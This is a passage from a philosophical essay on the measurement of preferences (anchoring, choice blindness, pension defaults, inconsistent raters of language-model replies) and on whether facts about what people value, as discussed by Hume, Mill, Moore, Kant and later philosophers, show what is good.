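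Later experiments have given mixed results. Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment and reported that it failed to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 students in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, so that everyone could see it was random. The students said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high numbers wanted €6.07 on average and those who rolled low ones wanted €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

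Ioannidis and colleagues also compared nineteen papers on the subject and found that arbitrary numbers moved people's valuations only where people might have taken the number as a hint about the price. In an earlier study, about a third of the participants thought even their social security number was informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review with 2,601 results, covers judgements of fact as well as prices. It reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one, or none, when the number was random or people had money at stake.

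This weakens the case that Ariely and colleagues made. A person who takes a number for a hint is mistaken about the world, but he may still know how much he likes wine. The difficulty remains, though, because few studies have used obviously random numbers, and the numbers people meet outside laboratories usually do look like hints. A default also looks like a hint. Madrian and Shea thought some workers left their money in the company's default fund because they took the default for advice.

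### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives a reason to be wary of what the workers would say if we asked them why they save. An experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After each choice, he handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to give them the other photograph.

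People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. According to Johansson, later interviews confirmed that people had missed the swap and weren't just too polite to mention it.

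The participants may not have cared much which face they got. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* notes that other people had judged the two faces in a pair equally attractive. But when the same research group let shoppers taste jam and smell tea and then swapped the samples, the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half of the swaps even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

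The swaps show that a person can sincerely and fluently give a reason that had nothing to do with what he did, though they don't show that people had no reason for their original choice. A worker whom the company enrolled by default may tell us that she has always believed in saving. If the company had left her out, she might have said something just as convincing about enjoying life while she is young.

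### Chater's flat mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the British psychologist Nick Chater argues from evidence of this kind that the brain improvises each thought as we need it. He thinks we have no store of beliefs, motives and values beneath the surface to look up, although we imagine that we do.

Chater discusses Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, who throws herself under a train. Readers can argue about whether she really wanted to die, but there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks much the same is true of a real woman who survived such an attempt. She could tell us why she had done it, but she would be interpreting her own behaviour, as a reader interprets Anna's.

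Chater thinks people improvise from precedents, much as judges decide new cases by looking at old ones, so their choices aren't random and each person has a recognisable character. In a 2014 experiment by Johansson, Chater and others, people who chose one of two faces but were handed the photograph of the other tended to pick that other face when they later saw the same pair again. They had apparently treated a choice they never made as a precedent.

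If Chater is right, the observer in the street can still learn that a man usually gives to beggars and predict that he will do so again. But no underlying value would explain the pattern. Nor could anyone find out what the 37 workers really want for their old age, because they would have no view about it until a form or a question prompted one.

This goes further than the evidence. Chater's examples mostly concern things people have had little reason to think about, such as strangers' faces. A mother would not stop caring whether her children had enough to eat just because her company changed a default. Chater could call her concern a very firm precedent, but a precedent that lasts for decades, guides thousands of acts and stays the same however the choice is worded is hard to distinguish from a settled value.

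### Preferences that settle with experience

Plott came to think that people discover what they want through practice. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people new to a task act on impulse and make mistakes. As they see the consequences, and if they have something to gain by choosing well, their choices come to reflect preferences they already had.

The reversals do shrink in some markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets by bidding in a repeated auction. By the fifth round, their bids mostly agreed with their choices. Collins and James (2015) contrast this result with Grether and Plott's earlier controls, under which the reversals had persisted.

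It is less clear that such people have discovered anything about themselves. Ioannidis and colleagues let their students trade the wine and then asked again for their prices. A student's price differed from the average in his trading group by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards. If each student had been finding out how much he liked wine, there would have been no reason for his price to move towards those of the strangers in his group. He may have been working out what the wine cost in the shops, or going along with the others.

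Plott's hypothesis is also little help with pensions. A bidder can learn from five auctions in an afternoon, but most people retire only once, and by the time they know whether they saved enough, it is too late to choose again.

We can sometimes tell whether a choice was a mistake or reflected what the person wanted, without waiting for experience to correct it. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students asked a high price for a bet that he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning. When the experimenter asked about it, he said he had overlooked the odds: "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". Another student saw the inconsistency in his answers just as clearly but said he wouldn't change them, so it is harder to say that he had made a mistake.

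Some workers who don't save seem to resemble the first student. James Choi and colleagues (2002) found that of every 100 employees they surveyed, 68 said they were saving too little. Of these 68, 24 planned to save more within the next two months, but only 3 had done so after four months. Watson might say that these people valued saving and failed to act on it. But people may also say they should save more because it sounds responsible, as they might say they should read more novels.

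### Three answers about the workers

In *behavioural welfare economics*, economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices conflict. They usually want to respect people's own preferences, so they have to decide which of the conflicting choices to respect.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rely on choices without guessing at the preferences behind them. They describe a choice by the set of available options, *X*, and the conditions in which the person chooses, *d*, such as the wording of a form. If C(X, d) is what he might choose, then he unambiguously prefers *x* to *y* when

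y is not in C(X, d) for any acceptable (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

A person unambiguously prefers *x* to *y* if he never takes *y* when he could have *x*. A worker who would save under either default therefore unambiguously prefers saving. For the 37 who follow the default, we can't tell from this rule which option they prefer unless we can dismiss the choices they make under one of the defaults. Bernheim and Rangel would dismiss a choice where there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that people misunderstood their options. A worker who never opened the company's letter didn't really choose to stay out of the plan. But she wouldn't have really chosen to join it under the other default either, so we would have to dismiss both choices.

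A company can instead require every employee to answer yes or no to joining its savings plan. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) found that one company that did this enrolled 28 percentage points more of its new employees than when it waited for them to sign up. If we count only these choices, many of the workers who follow the default seem to want to save. But requiring an immediate answer may itself suggest to workers that saving is important, so we have to assume that this method reveals what they want and that the others obscure it. Defending that assumption would probably involve a claim about what workers really want, which is the kind of claim Bernheim and Rangel had hoped to avoid.

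Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, instead infer preferences from the workers whom the default doesn't sway. Nobody at Madrian and Shea's company faced both defaults, so we can't observe directly which workers these are. But if no worker would do the opposite of whatever the default was, we can work out how many would follow the default and how many would make the same choice under either one.

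| | Saves if she must ask to join | Saves if she must ask to stay out | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| Follows the default | No | Yes | 37% |
| Wants not to save | No | No | 14% |

Of the 63 per cent of workers whom the default doesn't sway, about 78 per cent (49 ÷ 63) want to save. If the other workers have similar preferences, about 78 per cent of all workers would be better off in the plan, and the company should enrol people automatically.

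Workers who follow the default may not have similar preferences to those who would make the same choice whatever the default. Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment most affected the groups who had been least likely to join, such as young and poorly paid workers. A poorly paid worker may have better reasons than her manager for wanting the money now. Goldin and Reck suggest correcting for this by comparing workers of similar age and pay, but such workers can still want different things. Without some assumption about how the two groups' preferences compare, we know only that between 49 and 86 per cent of the workers want to save. Even that range assumes that each of the 37 per cent whose choice depends on the default has a preference that the default conceals.

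Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) reject this last assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They think behavioural economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, correcting for the shell's faults will show us what the agent inside wants. They object that psychologists have found no such agent.

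They imagine a customer in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with all the relevant information, unlimited attention, perfect self-control and faultless logic, he might still feel more like cake when he saw the cake first. This would not be an error of reasoning, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should like cake. Likewise, a worker who understood compound interest perfectly would still have to decide how much to care about herself at seventy, and her feelings about that might depend on how the company put the question.

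This seems right about some of the 37 workers and wrong about others. A woman who means to join the plan but keeps forgetting to post the form has a preference that her conduct doesn't show, and we can recognise it without believing in a perfectly rational inner self. Infante and colleagues can accept this, as long as we don't assume every worker is like her. Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by people's preferences. Since workers can join or leave under either default, this standard gives little guidance to the company, which still has to decide what happens to people who don't reply.

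### Ratings that may record no preference

Companies that train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies have a version of the same problem. Raters often disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on how a model might represent people's varied preferences instead of averaging them. That approach makes sense if each rater has a preference to represent.

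In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled preference for their ratings to record. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same question on some political issues were only weakly related to their earlier answers. A *constructed preference* is a judgement the rater forms on the spot from considerations that matter to her. She might weigh them differently another time, but her rating still tells us something about her values, whereas a non-attitude tells us nothing.

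To look for these, Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM collection of ratings for cases in which the same person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One rater scored a model's greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive.

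The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 per cent of the 44 inconsistent cases, but a much smaller share of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also chose between the two labels largely by looking at the content. They treated a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about, which helps explain why they labelled all the inconsistent ratings of such content as non-attitudes. But the rater may have liked a cheerful greeting on one day and found it irritating on another.

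In a second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a model were. When one person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help making a nuclear reactor's power surge while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

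These inconsistencies don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Raters' backgrounds and political views hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen them out in advance.

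Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings probably record stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better than another. They chose these two collections because the same people had rated the same or similar items more than once. Few collections include such repeated ratings, so nobody knows how common the problem is elsewhere. Consistency checks also can't show that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean kind, if each uses the word consistently.

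They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve the trained models. Either change would make the standard of harm stricter, because the consistent raters were stricter. But some inconsistent raters may be people who would settle on a more lenient view if they thought about it longer. A company that used only the consistent raters' judgments would be assuming that the inconsistent raters want much the same thing. Goldin and Reck make a similar assumption when they extend their estimate to the whole workforce.

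## Whether facts about valuing show what is worth valuing

Suppose an observer overcomes all these difficulties and establishes that nearly everyone in the country values the relief of distress, as the man with the ten pounds does. To answer a critic who still thinks the man's gift was wrong, we need a way to infer what is good from what people value.

### "Is" and "ought"

Hume's famous remark about this step comes at the end of an attack on philosophers, such as the English clergyman Samuel Clarke, who thought reason alone can tell right from wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume: Moral Philosophy*, Clarke thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine. He thought the wrongness lay in a relation between killer and victim, which reason detects in the same way it detects relations between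 numbers.

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, answers with the example of an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills it. The sapling is related to the oak as a murderer is to the parent he kills, since each destroys what produced it, but nobody blames the sapling. If Clarke objects that the sapling didn't choose to kill, Hume replies that a choice is only the cause of a killing and doesn't change the relation. This reply overlooks that Clarke could count intending someone's death as one of the relations that matter.

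Hume then asks whether wrongness might be a fact of some other kind. However closely we examine a murder, he says, we find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. We find the vice only when we look into ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

Hume then remarks that every moral system he has met begins with statements about what is the case, such as that God exists or that people behave in certain ways, and moves without warning to what people ought to do. He argues that because this "ought" expresses something new, writers should explain it and say how they can deduce it from statements of a quite different kind, which "seems altogether inconceivable".

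The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no conclusion about what ought to be follows validly from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare called this "Hume's Law". Other readers think Hume was only asking for an explanation that Clarke and his allies had not given and could not give by reason alone. On one version of this reading, nobody could have acquired the ideas of virtue and vice without feeling approval and disapproval, but once we have these ideas, we can reason from the effects of a character trait to a conclusion about its merit, as Hume often does.

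The wording slightly favours the second reading, since Hume asks for a reason and says only that the deduction *seems* inconceivable. But the choice of reading makes little difference to the observer, who wants to argue:

People value the relief of distress.
Therefore, the relief of distress is good.

The conclusion follows if she adds the premise that whatever people value is good. On the first reading she must add a premise like this, and on the second she must explain why she can move from one statement to the other. More surveys of what people value would not help her do either.

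### How Hume bases morals on feeling

Hume may seem to make the same inference himself. In the second *Enquiry*, he defines virtue as any quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". He says we then have only to examine "a plain matter of fact", namely which qualities have this effect. The science of man could apparently list the virtues by finding out what people approve of.

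In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume argues that we don't infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us. In feeling this particular kind of pleasure, "we in effect feel that it is virtuous". So a passer-by who approves of the gift to the beggar is not reasoning from a fact about his own feelings. By contrast, the observer who records his approval need not share it, just as a deaf person could learn which chords people find harmonious.

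Hume also allows that our feelings can mislead us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that we sympathise more with people who are close to us or like us, yet we don't think a neighbour's kindness is better than the same kindness in a stranger. We also admire a generous man who can't help anyone because he is in prison. Hume explains that we judge people from a "common point of view", by imagining how their character would normally affect those who deal with them. A whole town could therefore be wrong about a man if its people all judged him by their own interests.

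Someone might still ask why they should care what people approve of from this point of view. Hume replies that nothing can concern us more than our own feelings of pleasure and uneasiness, and that if these favour virtue, we need nothing more to guide our conduct. This is a good answer for someone who has those feelings, but it gives someone who lacks them no reason to change.

Hume did not think that whatever is natural is good. If "natural" means usual, he says, heroic virtue is as unnatural as the most brutal barbarity. Gambling is part of human nature, but he would not have recommended more lotteries for that reason.

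### Mill's argument from desire

Mill's defense of the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), relies much more directly on what people want. He accepts that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense. But he argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he says, people's desire for a thing is "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that it is desirable.

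He then argues as follows:

1. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
2. The general happiness is therefore a good to all people taken together.
3. People desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it, so happiness is the only thing good as an end.

The second step is doubtful because a group of people doesn't have a desire of its own. Every player in a tournament may want to win without anyone wanting them all to win.

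Mill calls the claim about desire in the third step "a question of fact and experience", which we can settle by practised self-observation with some help from observing others. If he is right, we could use the science of man to find out what is good. He discusses apparent exceptions, such as a miser who wants money for its own sake. Money was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but the miser has associated it with pleasure for so long that having it is now part of his happiness. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way. But he also says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. In that case nobody could observe a person who desired something without finding it pleasant, so observation could not test the claim.

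Mill thought that conduct is not always evidence of what is good, because people often continue from habit to do things they no longer desire. He says that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If a man gives to beggars every Friday, an observer who followed Mill would have to check that he still wants to before counting his giving as evidence of what is good.

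### Moore's objection

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought Mill's fallacy so obvious that it was "quite wonderful" Mill had failed to see it. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. "Are not bad desires also possible?" Moore asks. If "good" meant only "desired", we could not recommend a thing by calling it good, because we would only be telling people that they already desire it.

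Moore also rejected Mill's claim that people desire only happiness. When Moore wants a glass of port, the thought of drinking it gives him pleasure, and this pleasure may help cause his desire. But he says the port must be part of what he wants, because if he wanted only pleasure, his desire might just as well lead him to drink wormwood.

Mill's defenders reply that he offered people's desires as evidence and never said that "desirable" means "desired". In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill describes a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that can lead a reasonable mind to accept or reject a view. We trust our eyes although we sometimes misperceive things, and perhaps we can trust our desires in the same way. If people had tried something and nobody had ever wanted it for its own sake, it is hard to see what could convince us that it was good in itself.

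This is a fair answer to the charge that Mill confused two meanings of a word, although he sometimes claims more than his defenders do. For instance, he concludes that if his psychology is correct, "the principle of utility is proved".

Even if desires are only evidence of what is good, we need some way to tell when they mislead us. When a stick looks bent in water, we can take it out and look again, but it is less clear how to check a desire. A mother's sudden urge to drown her bawling child is no evidence that drowning it would be good, but we know this because we have already judged that the urge doesn't count.

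### Kant's refusal to begin with human nature

Kant thought that no evidence about human desires could establish a moral principle. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie applies to every rational being, not just humans. He argued that a rule based even slightly on experience of human nature might be useful, and everyone might follow it, but it could never be a moral law, because a moral law holds with absolute necessity and such a rule would depend on how people happen to be.

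Kant adds that we can't learn morality from examples. Before we can treat someone as a model, we have to judge that he is worth imitating, which requires a standard. Kant says we must compare even Jesus with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. Likewise, anyone who hoped to discover what is good by studying admirable people would first have to decide whom to admire. This argument is convincing even if we reject the rest of Kant's theory, although the standard might come from our feelings rather than pure reason.

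Kant did find a use for the study of human beings. He thought we need experience to judge where moral laws apply and to get people to follow them.

Hume had already answered a view like this when he was writing against Clarke. Knowing what virtue is, he says, differs from being moved to act on it. Anyone who claims that moral laws bind every rational mind must therefore show that they are necessarily connected with the will. Hume thinks this is impossible, because we learn what influences what only from experience. He also has a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three lines:

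1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot.
3. So moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

Hume supports the second premise by pointing out that a merchant can use arithmetic to work out how much she owes, but she pays only because she wants to settle the debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the conclusion follows. Even if reason can't move us directly and moral judgements can, reason might still produce those judgements. Similarly, a rumour can empty a bank, but only by causing a panic.

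Kant believed that the thought of duty moves people more powerfully than anything else. He says that even fairly young children feel its influence when they hear of someone who did right under great temptation and with no hope of reward. He appeals to "the most common observation", so he is making a claim about human psychology that the science of man could test. If the claim were false, Kant could still say that a moral law was valid even if it moved nobody.

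Hume's reply is more persuasive when we ask what is good *for* someone. Suppose we tell a man that a life of solitary prayer would be good for him, even though he would never care for it, however much he learned about it or tried it. He could reasonably ask in what sense it would be good for *him*.

### What people would want if they knew more

It seems that what is good for people should be something they could care about, but their desires are often mistaken. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that what is good for people is what they would want if they were well informed and had thought about it carefully.

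Hume had used a similar idea to explain how one opinion about a poem can be better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* dates his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" to 1757 and stresses that his views on beauty belong to his philosophy as a whole. In the essay, Hume argues that some critics are better judges than others, in reply to people who say that "All sentiment is right" because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. He says the better critics have delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense, and that where they agree, their verdict is the standard of taste.

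Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key shows, without relying on anyone's enjoyment, that the two men could detect what others missed. As Hume says, whether a critic has practice or is free from prejudice is also a question of fact. But the key doesn't show that people who enjoyed the wine without noticing the leather were wrong to enjoy it. To treat the two men's pleasure as the standard, we have to value delicacy already. Hume thought everyone does, which may be true, but then he is choosing the judges of what is valuable by relying on what people value.

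Hume also admitted that equally good critics can disagree. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age.

The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986) applied the idea to a person's own good. In one of his examples, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew all the facts and reasoned without error, he would want his actual, ignorant self to drink water, so on Railton's account water is good for him.

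Doctors can find out what milk does to a dehydrated traveller, and psychologists might predict what he would want if he knew. But they can't discover by the same methods that full information is the right condition for judging what is worth valuing. A father who vividly pictured every accident that could happen to his children might never want them to leave the house. We would probably say that the information had overwhelmed him, and we would be judging how a person *should* respond to it. A follower of Railton can reply that people usually accept correction by facts. The traveller would be grateful to anyone who told him about the milk. That is good evidence that people care about being informed, and it makes the condition much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are right to care.

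David Lewis, who imagined the interpreter of Karl, proposed a related account in 1989. He held that we value something when we desire to desire it, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value it. On his view, something is good if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Pigden reports in *Desiring to Desire* that Lewis introduced this account with the joke, "I am the person Moore warned you against". Moore had attacked the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire. Pigden thinks Moore's target was Bertrand Russell, who had suggested this definition in an 1897 paper to a secret Cambridge society. Russell had concluded from it that ethics is a branch of empirical psychology.

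Moore's *open question argument* was meant to refute all such definitions. We can sensibly ask whether the things we desire to desire are good. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", the question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Pigden explains why most philosophers now find the argument inconclusive. A correct definition need not be obvious, since otherwise philosophers could never discover one. Two expressions with different meanings can also refer to the same property, as "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same substance.

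Pigden still thinks that Moore's argument carries some weight. Science fiction writers have imagined aliens who see human beings as a blight that will spread from planet to planet. We can conceive that the aliens are right and that our extinction would be good, although even ideal human beings would not want to want it. Pigden offers this as evidence against Lewis's definition, not proof. The example concerns what is good for the universe, and gives little reason to think that extinction might be good for *people*.

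Psychologists could perhaps measure how fully someone has imagined a thing. But a man who spends years imagining his revenge in detail may come to want it more and be glad that he does. If Lewis's followers call this the wrong kind of imagining, they can't have learned that by measuring how vivid it is.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that the right thing to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He expected fully rational people to agree in the end. Nobody can test that claim without first deciding who counts as fully rational, and people disagree about that even in simple gambling puzzles. Some people may also have no definite preference, even if fully rational. The cafeteria customer whose choice of cake or fruit depends on the display might still choose differently from day to day after learning everything about both.

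### Can an end be irrational?

Knowledge and reflection might also leave a person with terrible ends. Hume contrasts Oedipus, who killed his father without recognizing him, with the emperor Nero, who knowingly had his mother killed. Better information would have stopped Oedipus. Hume says that Nero's fault lay in his feelings, which had hardened against duty and humanity. If Nero would still have wanted his mother dead after the fullest reflection, we can't use an account like Railton's to say that her death was bad for him.

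Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Some philosophers would call that preference irrational. Hume could still condemn it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but only because we have feelings as well as reason.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects to what follows from Hume's stated view that reason only finds efficient means to our ends. On that view, reason can't criticise a man who wants only to count blades of grass, an example from the philosopher John Rawls. Nor can it criticise Howard Hughes, the American tycoon, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and accumulating land and money. These ends seem plainly irrational to Piper.

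Other scholars have tried to show that Hume avoids this result. They cite his calm passions and the "steady and general view" by which we correct for our momentary position, and suggest that he thought ends irrational when they fail this test. Piper argues that Hume's texts, taken together, count against this reading. That seems correct, because a calm passion is still a passion, and Hume says in the second *Enquiry* that reason can never account for our ultimate ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another dispute, over whether he thought reason even requires us to take the means to our ends, but both sides agree that he thought reason can't judge the ends themselves.

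Piper also raises a difficulty for philosophers who defend a moral theory by arguing that any rational person would choose it, whatever her ends. If the theory served every end, it would serve immoral ones too. If these philosophers assume the person choosing is benevolent, they get a more moral result, but someone who isn't benevolent has no reason to accept it.

Accounts of informed desire involve much the same choice. If the ideal conditions include only knowledge and consistency, psychologists might be able to work out what people would want under them, but the man who counts grass might still want to count it. We could exclude him by requiring ideal people to be sane and humane, but we would then be using our own judgement of what is worth wanting.

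Knowledge alone could still settle many disagreements. The man with the ten pounds and his critic may both want fewer people to sleep on the street, and disagree only about whether gifts to beggars help. A good study might then lead them to agree. But they might both accept its results and still differ, because one cares more about the beggar's hunger today and the other about the beggar's prospects next year. The science of man could describe this difference without showing which of them was right.
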